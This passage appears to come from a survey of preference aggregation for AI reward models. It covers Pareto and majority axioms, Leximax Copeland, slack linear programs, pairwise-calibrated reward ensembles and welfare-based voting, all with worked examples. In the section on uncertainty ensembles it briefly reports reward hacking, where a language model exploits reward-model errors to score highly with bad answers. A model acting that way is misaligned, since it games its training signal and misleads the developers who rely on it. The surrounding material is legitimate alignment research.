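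Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure in terms of a limited budget for the weights. The annotators disagree about every pair except Y and Z, and a large reward gap on a disputed pair raises the loss in either direction because it strongly contradicts some of them. The fit therefore keeps the weights small, and pairs whose differences are large or point in a common direction have the most influence on how it divides the limited total between features. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly lowers the loss. If all the annotators agreed on everything, the fit could scale up the weights until every pair was ranked correctly.

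A reversal between two nearly identical responses does little harm by itself, but the same weights also score new responses. A much shorter and clearer rewrite of Y, with length −1 and clarity 0.5, would greatly please all three annotators but get a lower reward than Y.

### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues prove that minimising a loss on majority labels produces the majority order whenever a linear reward can produce it. However, this method does not guarantee Pareto optimality, and neither does any other linear rule that relies only on which option the majority prefers in each pair.

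The example with R, G and B at lengths 0, 1 and 2 shows why. The majority prefers B to R, B to G and R to G, and any reachable order has to overrule at least one of these preferences. In the example, everyone prefers R to G, but this unanimity can't be inferred from the majority directions alone. If the two R supporters instead ranked R over B over G, the directions would be the same, but everyone would prefer B to G. A rule that returns one fixed order for these directions must therefore reverse a unanimous preference in one of the two cases. The proof by Ge and colleagues uses a more elaborate case of this kind, in which a linear reward can express each annotator's ranking.

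Their own rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, therefore uses both the majority directions and a list of the unanimous pairs. It fills the ranking from the top:

1. Take the unplaced responses in order of Copeland score.
2. For each one, check whether some weights $\theta$ put it in the next position while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous pair.
3. Place the first response that passes, and repeat for the next position.

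The check in step 2 is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It tests whether any weights satisfy $r_\theta(a)\ge r_\theta(b)+1$ for every pair in which $a$ must rank above $b$. The whole procedure solves at most about $m^2$ of these programs. For the four responses above, the rule returns the Copeland order W, X, Z, Y because that order is reachable.

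Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies majority consistency as well as both axioms. It also satisfies winner monotonicity, meaning that the top response stays on top if an annotator moves it up. These guarantees cover only the responses that people voted on. The rule's weights can also score new responses, but those scores are not guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences.

The rule also assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from some weights. If no weights are consistent with all the unanimous pairs, the rule cannot fill even the first position. It doesn't need everyone's full ranking, only the unanimous pairs and the majority directions, which Ge and colleagues suggest estimating from samples. Estimating unanimity this way is fragile, since a single careless vote removes a pair from the unanimous pairs. Ge and colleagues present the work as theory and did not try to outperform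 existing methods.

Ge and colleagues show that choosing the reachable order with the least total disagreement, as Kemeny would, also fails Pareto optimality. This method does keep Kemeny's separability, which means that if it gives the same ranking for two separate groups of annotators, it gives that ranking again when their votes are combined. Adding the unanimous pairs as constraints restores Pareto optimality but loses separability.

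### Richer reward models and better data

With completely free rewards, the standard fit never reverses a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it still can with more restricted rewards, even when they are more flexible than a weighted sum of features. For any fixed degree $k$, they construct a case with three annotators and $k(k+1)+2$ responses in which fitting a polynomial reward of that degree fails both axioms. They prove a similar failure of Pareto optimality for small neural networks with one hidden layer, and conjecture that it extends to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

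The counterexample has to grow with the model. It needs eight responses for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10. So the theorem rules out a guarantee for any fixed model on all possible data, but it gives little indication of how often a large reward model reverses a unanimous preference in practice. The proofs also keep the features fixed, while developers often train them along with the weights, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

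Hollender and Kraiczy have more success changing the data. They return to linear rewards and treat each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two annotators differ, the standard fit is Pareto optimal, even for pairs of responses that nobody has compared.

The proof relies on symmetry. With such data, an annotator's loss depends only on the size of $\theta$ and its angle to the annotator's own weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. If $\theta$ goes against a direction that everyone prefers, tilting it towards that direction without changing its size can reduce its angle to every annotator's weights at once. This lowers everyone's loss, so the original $\theta$ was not the best fit.

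Real comparisons are far less uniform than this, but developers can make them more uniform. They can divide each difference between feature vectors by its length before computing the loss. To even out the directions, they can give more weight to comparisons in rare directions or collect more of them. Both steps matter, since Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can fail when the directions are uniform but the lengths vary.

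In the example with W, X, Y and Z, equalising the lengths changes the weights to about −0.4 for length and 2.0 for clarity. Z now beats Y, as all three annotators want, but X beats W, although two of the three prefer W. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly uniform data.

They are not sure that this is a loss. Suppose annotators fall into two groups with different weights. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to match the first group exactly if that group has 51% of the votes, and to match the second group exactly if the first has 49%. A developer may well prefer a compromise that shifts gradually with the size of the groups. They also treat the "annotators" in their model mainly as written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a handful of principles will often agree unanimously, while a large crowd rarely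 does. Pareto optimality is therefore most useful for reward models trained on a few principles.

### Allowing each response some slack

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* starts from the opposite end. It takes the features and votes as they are, and measures how far a linear reward would have to bend to satisfy the axioms. Each response $a$ gets an individual correction $\varepsilon_a$, called its slack, so that its reward is $\langle\theta,x_a\rangle+\varepsilon_a$. A linear program then finds the smallest total correction:

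$$\min_{\theta,\,\varepsilon}\;\sum_a|\varepsilon_a| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle\theta,x_a-x_b\rangle+\varepsilon_a-\varepsilon_b\ge\eta \;\text{ for all }(a,b)\in P.$$

The set $P$ contains every pair in which a majority prefers $a$ to $b$, except for some pairs that the method drops to break cycles. It never drops a pair on which the annotators are unanimous. The margin $\eta$ is the smallest reward gap that counts as a preference. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights could make the slack look arbitrarily small.

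This program always has a solution, unlike Leximax Copeland, and it requires solving one program instead of up to $m^2$. With the slack included, the rewards satisfy both axioms and rank any Condorcet winner first. The total slack is at most about $\eta m^2/4$, and some sets of votes require at least half that much.

In the earlier example, R, G and B have lengths 0, 1 and 2. With $\eta=1$, the optimal solution has a weight of 0.5 on length and a slack of −1.5 for G. The rewards are then 1 for B, 0 for R and −1 for G, which is the majority order.

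Slack exists only for responses that people have judged, however. A new response gets a reward from $\theta$ alone, and in this example $\theta$ alone ranks the responses B, G, R, against the unanimous preference. A second program therefore adds a penalty for pairs that $\theta$ gets wrong by itself:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\varepsilon,\,u}\;\sum_a|\varepsilon_a|+\lambda\sum_{(a,b)\in P}u_{ab}, \qquad u_{ab}\ge\eta-\langle\theta,x_a-x_b\rangle,\quad u_{ab}\ge 0,$$

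with the earlier constraints still in place. Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Ideally $u_{ab}$ would be 1 for each wrong pair and 0 otherwise, but that version is too hard to solve at scale, so $u_{ab}$ measures how far the pair falls short of the margin.

The penalty doesn't help in the example. A weight of 0.5 already minimises it, because the order B, G, R gets one of the three pairs wrong, while R, G, B gets two wrong. The penalty is the same for a unanimous pair as for a 3–2 pair. Both programs use only the direction of each majority, so the impossibility result of Ge and colleagues applies to the linear part of the reward, which for some votes must reverse a unanimous preference.

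### The test on the Habermas Machine data

The paper tests both programs on votes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which a language model writes statements to help groups find common ground. In each election, five people ranked four statements on a topic. The test combined 500 elections, with 2,000 statements in total, and used 768 features per statement from a standard text-embedding model.

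It then measured the percentage of relations in $P$ that the weights $\theta$ reversed without any slack. This was 1.39% for the program with the added penalty, 1.59% for the program without it, and 17.51% for a linear Bradley–Terry model.

These figures are for the votes the programs were fitted to, not for held-out questions. Three comparisons between neighbours fix a ranking of four statements, so 500 questions impose about 1,500 constraints on 768 adjustable weights. With only about two constraints per weight, a linear function can match many accidental patterns in the votes. The paper also compressed the original 768 features into fewer, and those results suggest that much of the advantage comes from matching such patterns.

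| Features | All relations reversed: slack program | All relations reversed: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous relations reversed: slack program | Unanimous relations reversed: Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 200 | 22.12% | 24.40% | 8.44% | 6.70% |
| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

With 150 features, the slack program with the penalty is only about two percentage points better overall than the Bradley–Terry model, and it reverses more unanimous preferences at every size below 768. A method that counts every majority equally will sometimes reverse a 5–0 vote in order to follow two 3–2 votes. In the example with R, G and B, the slack program likewise gets more pairs right in total but reverses the unanimous one, while the Bradley–Terry fit keeps the unanimous pair and overrules two narrow majorities.

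The comparison favours the slack programs in two other ways. They optimise agreement with majority directions, which is what the test measures, while the Bradley–Terry model fits the full vote counts. The Bradley–Terry solver also stopped after at most 100 iterations, so it may not have reached its best fit. A fairer test would fit a Bradley–Terry model to majority labels, run it to convergence, and compare both methods on questions neither was trained on.

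## Several reward functions that reproduce the vote shares

The standard fit ranks the three responses R, B, G, an order that none of the five annotators holds. Majority labels give B, R, G, which is the order of the three B supporters and overrules the other two annotators wherever they differ. Both methods require one reward function to represent all the annotators. In their paper on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues drop this requirement. They use several reward functions, each with its own consistent order of the responses, and weight them so that, for every pair, the total weight of the functions preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

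Each reward function is meant to express a coherent viewpoint. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe disagreement as a signal the model should be required to preserve.

A developer could also sort annotators into groups and fit one reward function to each. Halpern and colleagues object that people's preferences change with context, that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups supply too little data. Their method doesn't need to know who cast which vote, so no reward function in their ensemble corresponds to a particular person. The people whose votes a function matches on a medical question may differ from those whose votes it matches on a poem.

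### Pairwise calibration

A reward ensemble consists of $k$ reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that are non-negative and sum to one. The share of the ensemble that prefers $y$ to $y'$ is the total weight of the functions that give $y$ the higher reward:

$$\hat p(x,y,y')=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y)>r_j(x,y')\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

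$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(\hat p(x,y,y')-p(x,y,y')\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $p$ is the annotators' vote share and the average runs over random prompts and over pairs of responses that the base model generates. If $\varepsilon=0$, the ensemble is perfectly calibrated.

In the five-annotator example, two reward functions are enough to reproduce the vote shares. One ranks R over G over B and has weight 0.4, and the other ranks B over R over G and has weight 0.6.

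| Comparison | Function with weight 0.4 | Function with weight 0.6 | Ensemble's share | Annotators' vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R over G | yes | yes | 100% | 100% |
| B over R | no | yes | 60% | 60% |
| B over G | no | yes | 60% | 60% |

No other mixture of rankings fits these numbers. Everyone prefers R to G, so every function with positive weight must rank R above G, which leaves R > G > B, R > B > G and B > R > G. Only B > R > G puts B above R, so its weight must be 0.6 to match the 60% who prefer B to R. That also accounts for all of the 60% who prefer B to G, so R > B > G gets no weight. Usually, though, many ensembles reproduce the same vote shares, and a calibrated one need not match the real groups of annotators.

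The definition uses only the order of the rewards, so a single reward function has to predict 0% or 100% for every pair. The best single order in the example is B, R, G, with a mean squared error of 0.107. This is a harsh way to score a Bradley–Terry model, because the gaps between its rewards also carry information about disagreement. If the gaps in the standard fit are converted to probabilities, its error is only about 0.03, although it still can't reach zero.

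Adding a response doesn't change how a perfectly calibrated ensemble splits on the existing ones. The ensemble splits 60% to 40% for B over R whether or not G is on the list, while the standard fit reverses its order of B and R when G is added. Such an ensemble can also reproduce a Condorcet cycle. In the earlier example of three annotators whose majorities form a cycle, three equally weighted functions match every 2–1 vote, even though each function's own ranking has no cycle.

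### Ensembles that measure uncertainty

Researchers have long trained several reward models to estimate how uncertain a reward is, rather than to reproduce vote shares. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes such ensembles as the predominant way to estimate this uncertainty. In the simplest version, developers train the same model several times with different random seeds and treat the variance of the scores as the uncertainty. For example, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates this variance from ten reward models trained independently on the same data.

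A language model can exploit errors in a reward model to get high scores for bad answers, which is called reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members tend to make similar errors. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

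The members of an uncertainty ensemble all estimate the same reward function, so more data should bring them closer together. With unlimited votes on R, G and B, ten standard reward models would all rank R first, and therefore above B, although 60% of the annotators prefer B to R. A calibrated ensemble would still be split 60–40 in favor of B, because the differences between its members represent disagreement between annotators.

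Papers sometimes group the two kinds of ensemble together. Fang and colleagues, for instance, list both under "ensemble-based reward models". The difference matters when a developer decides how to handle high variance. If the variance reflects model uncertainty about a response, lowering the response's score is a sensible precaution. In a calibrated ensemble, the same rule would lower the score of every response that people disagree about.

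### Why an exact match is hard to find

If every annotator has a consistent ranking, a perfectly calibrated ensemble always exists, because a developer could include one reward function per annotator, all weighted equally. With $m$ responses to one prompt, the ensemble never needs more than $m(m-1)/2+1$ functions, which is 4 for three responses and 46 for ten. Each ranking can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each pair of responses, and the vote shares of a population are a weighted average of these lists. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in $d$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of them. Here $d$ is the number of pairs, $m(m-1)/2$.

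Halpern and colleagues prove that finding this ensemble is nevertheless NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every vote share. Anyone with a fast method for finding it could also test whether a given set of vote shares can come from consistent rankings, by running the method and checking whether its answer fits. A general result in optimisation turns a fast test of this kind into a fast way to minimise any weighted sum of the shares, and the minimum always occurs at a single ranking. With suitably chosen weights, that ranking is the one that reverses the fewest arrows in a given diagram of preferences. Finding it is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard and closely related to finding the Kemeny ranking.

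Economists face the same problem when they test whether people's choices are consistent with a mixture of rankings. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove that this test is also NP-hard.

When there are few responses, a simple check shows whether any mixture of rankings can produce the vote shares. Suppose 70% prefer R to B, 70% prefer B to G and 70% prefer G to R. A ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so the three shares can add up to at most 200% in any mixture of rankings. Here they add up to 210%, so no mixture can produce them. *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders* (Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta, 2024) recounts that checking every set of three responses in this way is enough for up to five responses, but not for six or more. Researchers have looked for a concise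 general test for over 60 years without finding one.

Vote shares can pass the check even when no set of rankings could produce them, as an example with six responses shows. Take three long answers, L1, L2 and L3, and three short ones, S1, S2 and S3. Everyone prefers L1 to S2 and S3, L2 to S1 and S3, and L3 to S1 and S2. People split evenly on all other pairs, so half prefer S1 to L1, half prefer S2 to L2, and half prefer S3 to L3. Every set of three responses passes the check, but nobody can hold two of these last three preferences at once. For example, someone who prefers S1 to L1 and S2 to L2 would have to rank L2 over S1, S1 over L1, L1 over S2, and S2 over L2, which is circular. The shares of people holding each of the three preferences can therefore add up to at most 100%, but here they add up to 150%.

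Real datasets can contain impossible vote shares like these even if every annotator is consistent, because a different small group of people usually judges each pair. If three people each judge a different pair from R, G and B and their votes form a cycle, the recorded shares add up to 300%. The closest ensemble gives each preference in the cycle a share of two thirds, for a squared error of 0.11 per pair. An exact match to the recorded votes isn't desirable in that case, since the votes partly reflect who happened to judge which pair.

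### How many functions are enough

An approximate match needs far fewer functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that for any $\varepsilon$ there is an $\varepsilon$-calibrated ensemble with

$$k=\Big\lceil\frac{1}{4\varepsilon}\Big\rceil$$

reward functions, where the brackets mean rounding up. This number doesn't depend on how many annotators, prompts or responses there are.

The proof works like an opinion poll. Draw $k$ annotators at random, allowing repeats, and give each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. If a fraction $p$ of the population prefers $y$ to $y'$, the number of drawn annotators who agree follows a binomial distribution. The expected squared error of the ensemble's share is the variance of this poll:

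$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big]=\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\le\frac{1}{4k}.$$

The bound holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over all pairs. If random ensembles have an average error of at most $1/(4k)$, at least one ensemble has an error no greater than that.

Ten functions therefore suffice for $\varepsilon=0.025$, a typical error of about 16 percentage points, which is enough to turn a 60–40 majority into a minority. Reducing the typical error to 5 points, or $\varepsilon=0.0025$, takes 100 functions by this argument. A well-chosen ensemble can be much smaller than a random one. For example, the two functions in the five-annotator example have no error.

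The theorem only shows that a small ensemble exists. Its proof uses the annotators' true reward functions, which nobody observes, and assumes that the chosen type of reward model can express every annotator's preferences. Still, it addresses the concern that a diverse population might need thousands of reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prefer a small ensemble on principle, because they worry that models tailored to each individual would reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

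### Removing extreme members

An ensemble can match the vote shares and still contain a function that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues measure how extreme a function is by its disagreement score $\Phi(r)$, the chance that the function differs from a random annotator on a random pair. In the example, the function with the order B, R, G scores 27% and the one with the order R, G, B scores 40%. The score is the Kemeny rule's total disagreement expressed as a rate (here, 4 and 6 disagreements out of 15). In *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, Micha describes an ensemble without outliers as one in which no ranking has a Kemeny score much worse than the best.

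Write $\Phi_{\min}$ for the lowest score that any reward function can reach. For a chosen $\beta\ge 2$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of the training objective), a function in an $\varepsilon$-calibrated ensemble counts as an outlier if

$$\Phi(r)>\beta\,\Phi_{\min}+(\beta+1)\sqrt\varepsilon.$$

The theorem says that outliers have at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the total weight, and that a developer can remove them and still have an ensemble with an error of at most

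$$\Big(\sqrt\varepsilon+\frac{1}{\beta-1}\Big)^2.$$

The argument is simplest when calibration is perfect. Let $r^\star$ be the function that disagrees least with the population, on an average fraction $\Phi_{\min}$ of pairs. The ensemble's members split as the annotators do, so $r^\star$ also differs from a randomly drawn member on an average fraction $\Phi_{\min}$ of pairs. Because this is an average, at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the weight can be on members that differ from $r^\star$ on more than $(\beta-1)\Phi_{\min}$ of pairs. Every other member differs from $r^\star$ on at most $(\beta-1)\Phi_{\min}$ of pairs, and $r^\star$ disagrees with the population on $\Phi_{\min}$, so that member disagrees with the population on at most $\beta\,\Phi_{\min}$ of pairs.

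To remove the outliers, a developer sorts the functions by how far they are from the ensemble's predicted vote shares, drops the most distant ones up to the permitted weight, and rescales the remaining weights. This requires no further votes and changes each predicted share by at most the weight removed.

The guarantee is useful when people mostly agree. Suppose the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, the best single function disagrees with a random annotator on 5% of pairs, and $\beta=11$. The outliers are then the functions that disagree with the population on more than 55% of pairs. Together they have at most 10% of the weight, and removing them causes a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

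The bound gives little information when the population is divided. For the five annotators, the threshold is already above 100% at $\beta=4$, so nothing can count as an outlier. The same happens with a ten-function ensemble at $\varepsilon=0.025$ once $\beta$ reaches 6, however much people agree. A smaller $\beta$ allows more than a fifth of the weight to be removed, which could remove a view held by a large minority. The score doesn't distinguish harmful viewpoints from unpopular ones, and a developer who prunes too much would bring back the problem the ensemble was meant to solve.

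### Learning from a limited number of votes

So far we have assumed that the true vote shares are known. A real dataset has $N$ pairs, each with votes from only $n$ people, so training can only compare the ensemble with the recorded shares. Halpern and colleagues show that the expected error on recorded shares equals the true calibration error plus a constant. This constant is the sampling noise in the votes, which is $p(1-p)/n$ for a pair with vote share $p$. For a 60–40 pair with five votes, it is 0.048, so even a perfect ensemble would appear to have that much error. Because the constant is the same for every ensemble, the ensemble that best fits the recorded votes should also be close to the best one for the population.

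The generalisation theorem shows that, with high probability, the error measured on the data is close to the true error plus the constant, for all ensembles of size $k$ at once. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, and it grows with the number of functions and the flexibility of each one. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of comparisons that the reward functions could answer in every possible combination of ways. It is at most $d$ if each reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features.

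The theorem even covers datasets with a single vote per pair, because similar pairs can make up for the missing votes. But the bound requires an impractical number of comparisons, about two billion to guarantee a gap below 0.1 for eight linear reward functions on 768 features. Bounds of this type cover the worst case and are usually very pessimistic, so this one is mainly a reason to keep the ensemble small.

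### Training the functions one at a time

Searching for all the functions and weights at once is impractical. Halpern and colleagues instead use forward stagewise additive modelling, a standard statistical technique that adds one component at a time and fits each new one to the errors that remain:

1. Start from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, and turn it into a reward model. Train it on soft labels, so that $\sigma(r_1(x,y)-r_1(x,y'))$ comes as close as possible to the recorded vote share in squared error.
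2. For each pair, compute the residual, which is the recorded vote share minus the current ensemble's share.
3. Train a new reward model from the same starting point, this time with the residual as the target instead of the vote share.
4. Add the new model to the ensemble. Then keep all the reward functions fixed and choose the weights again to minimise the squared error.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the error on a separate validation set no longer falls.

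The ensemble's share depends on which response each function gives the higher reward. This comparison jumps from 0 to 1 and provides no useful gradient for training, so steps 1 and 3 replace it with the smooth function $\sigma$. Each round requires another fine-tuning run, so training eight functions takes about eight times as much compute as training one.

The table shows the results of fitting reward functions to the votes for R, G and B, assuming that each function can give any response any reward, every fit is exact, and each pair appears in the data in both orders. The residuals are for R over G, B over R, and B over G.

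| Round | Residuals before the round | New function's order | Weights after the round | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | R, B, G | 1 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 0, +0.60, −0.40 | G, B, R | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.062 |
| 3 | +0.33, +0.27, −0.07 | B, R, G | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.027 |
| 4 | +0.20, 0, −0.20 | R, G, B | 0, 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 0 |

In round 1, the function follows the Borda order and overstates the support for R against B. The later rounds correct this, and by round 4 the ensemble contains both orders that the annotators actually hold. Refitting the weights then removes the two functions whose orders no annotator holds.

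This success depends on how the pairs are listed. Since $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, a residual of 0 for a pair listed in one order trains the new function to strongly prefer the second response. Listing each pair in both orders makes the effective target 0.5 plus the residual, so a residual of 0 trains the function toward indifference. If each pair is listed only once, with the majority's choice first, round 3 produces a function that gets no weight and the error stays at 0.062.

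The function from round 2 also shows that a function with a consistent order need not represent any annotator's viewpoint. It ranks G first and R last, although all five annotators prefer R to G. It is in the ensemble only because it cancels part of the first function's error. If a developer stopped after round 2, this function would have a weight of 33% in the ensemble. After round 3, it would have a weight of 20%.

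Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for a fixed list of items, without reward models, in *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*. Their algorithm starts from random weights, then alternates between finding the best set of rankings for the current weights and the best weights for the current rankings. The stagewise procedure can only change the weights of earlier rankings, but this algorithm can also revise the rankings themselves. They tested it on a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, giving it only the vote share for each of the 45 pairs. The average error in reproducing these shares was 34 percentage points with one ranking, 9 with two, and less than 3 with four.

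The four rankings had weights of 41%, 31%, 18% and 11%. Two put fatty tuna first, while the 18% ranking put it last and favoured sea urchin and cucumber roll. Aledo and colleagues describe this ranking as a counterweight to the dominant trend. It may represent people who dislike fatty tuna, or it may partly be there to make the totals match the vote shares, like the function that ranks G first.

They also show why it matters when to stop adding rankings. In one test, they simulated two equally large groups with some noise in the individual rankings. With two rankings allowed, the method recovered weights of 50% and 50%. With four allowed, it fitted the votes better but split the population into groups of about 40%, 39%, 11% and 10%, and the extra groups only reflected noise. Checking the error on separate validation data, as in step 5, helps to guard against this.

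### Using the ensemble

A developer can train a separate language model on each reward function, which gives a set of models with the same weights as the functions. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use them:

- The system can show the user an answer from every model, which suits brainstorming, open-ended advice and policy questions.
- It can merge these answers into a single statement that tries to accommodate all of them.
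- It can choose the model that best fits a preference the user has declared.
- It can pick a model at random according to the weights and return only that model's answer.

In the example, random picking would return B about 60% of the time and R about 40%. The standard fit, with strong optimisation, returns R almost always. Voting theorists call random picking of this kind random dictatorship, because it chooses one voter at random and follows that voter's first choice. It keeps the output varied over many requests, which is useful for stories, images and recommendations. It works poorly for safety, because a dangerous answer that a tenth of the ensemble ranked first would reach a tenth of users. Halpern and colleagues accept that for highly sensitive questions a neutral answer or a refusal is often better than one that reflects the population's views.

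Halpern and colleagues argue that a system that chooses a viewpoint for each user needs several models, because a single model instructed to adopt a perspective often produces inconsistent or stereotyped answers. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, take a related approach to steering in simulated driving and robotics. They extract a few shared directions of preference from anonymous votes, then ask each new user for some comparisons to work out how much weight to give each direction. Each person gets a new blend of these directions, rather than a choice between ready-made viewpoints as in the calibrated ensemble.

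The viewpoints may not differ much. On whether the Bible is based on facts, five functions from one ensemble all selected cautious answers that differed mostly in tone and emphasis.

Calibrated rewards also don't guarantee calibrated behaviour, because training only tilts each language model towards higher rewards, so it still sometimes produces the response that its reward function ranks lower. Suppose that the rewards for B and R differ by 1 under both functions in the example, that $\beta$, the strength of the reward in training, is 1, and that the base model produces both responses equally often. Each language model then produces the response with the higher reward only 73% of the time, and the mixture produces B about 55% of the time instead of 60%. A larger $\beta$ brings the mixture closer to 60%. Halpern and colleagues considered defining calibration by the language models' behaviour,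 but chose the order of the rewards because it is easier to analyse and doesn't depend on the base model.

None of this produces a single ranking of the responses, which a developer may still need, for instance to choose one answer to show every user. The ensemble can supply vote shares for responses that no annotator has judged, but a voting rule has to turn those shares into an order. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* takes this step with its own reward models, which are used as a jury to judge a language model's candidate answers. With the two calibrated functions in the example, Borda ranks R first and Copeland ranks B first, as they do with the original five votes.

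## A model of each annotator, followed by a vote

Developers who know which annotator cast each vote can learn each annotator's preferences, predict how that person would rank new responses, and combine the predicted rankings with a voting rule. They don't need an ensemble of anonymous viewpoints. Supporters of this approach want developers to choose the rule openly, whereas the standard fit applies Borda even if the developer never considered a rule.

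### Elections among models

The approach is older than its use in language models. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, asked what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and every option kills someone. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people had judged such dilemmas, about 14 each. A list $x$ of 23 features describes each outcome, such as how many people die and whether they were crossing legally. Voter $i$ has a list of weights $\beta_i$, and prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ with probability

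$$P_i(x \succ z)=\Phi\big(\beta_i\cdot(x-z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic function.

A car can't run a million models in a split second, so the team averaged everyone's weights into one summary model. They proved that the option with the highest utility in this model wins under Borda, Copeland and any other voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking.

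Averaging makes the choice of rule seem unimportant by removing the disagreement that makes rules differ. Borda and Copeland pick different winners from the real votes of the five annotators, but on a summary of five models, one per annotator, both would pick the response with the highest average utility. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model's winner matched the Borda winner among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The team didn't test how often it matches the winners of other rules.

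Many of the individual models were probably poor, because Moral Machine had fewer comparisons per voter than features. In simulations with ten features, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter gave the right election winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. With twenty features, models learned from 30 comparisons gave the right winner only 74.6% of the time. Over a million people, however, many of the errors should cancel out.

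*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) involved far fewer people and collected more comparisons from each. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, built models of their own views, and these models voted on where food donations should go. Many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted roughly 90% of choices. The participants also felt confident that the models voting for them represented their beliefs.

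### Predicting who will agree with a statement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, brought the approach to language models. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in groups of four or five, and asked them questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. Each round had four steps:

1. Every participant wrote a short opinion.
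2. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate consensus statements.
3. A reward model read the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how strongly that participant would agree.
4. A welfare function combined the predictions for each candidate into one number, and the participants rated the candidate with the highest number.

The reward model relies on a written opinion instead of a voting history, so it can make predictions for someone who has never rated anything. If $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$, the welfare function is

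$$W_\rho=\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^{\,1-\rho}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\rho}}.$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets how much weight the least satisfied people get. At $\rho=0$ the function is the average. As $\rho$ approaches 1, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks candidates by the product of the scores. As $\rho$ grows further, it approaches the lowest score in the group.

With $\rho=0$, participants preferred the chosen statements to those of a model that was only prompted more than 70% of the time. They also preferred the best of these statements to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time. Groups that were split at the start unanimously supported one of the statements in 41% of rounds. People whose opinions the model had not seen rated its statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, so the statements reflected the particular group.

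But much of this success came from better writing. In a regression on the participants' ratings, choosing among candidates by predicted welfare had a coefficient of 0.12, while fine-tuning the writing model had one of 0.40. Changing the welfare function also didn't have the expected effect. In the only comparison with a clear difference, statements chosen for the highest average had better minimum agreement than those chosen for the highest minimum. Bakker and colleagues suspect that the average rule already helps the least satisfied members. Prediction error may also have contributed, because a single bad prediction can decide the minimum. And 16 statements from one model may have been too similar for the rule to matter.

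### The same scores, three different winners

The rule matters more when the candidates really differ. Suppose we add a neutral response, N, to the five annotators' choices, and their personal reward models give the scores below. Each annotator ranks R, G and B in the same order as before, but one of the three B supporters strongly dislikes R.

| Response | Two R supporters | Two B supporters | Third B supporter | Average | Minimum | Borda total |
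|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 8 | 7 | 2 | 6.4 | 2 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6.8 | 2 | 9 |
| N | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 8 |
| G | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 2 |

B has the highest average because its supporters like it so much. N has the highest minimum because nobody minds it, and R has the highest Borda total because four of the five annotators rank it first or second.

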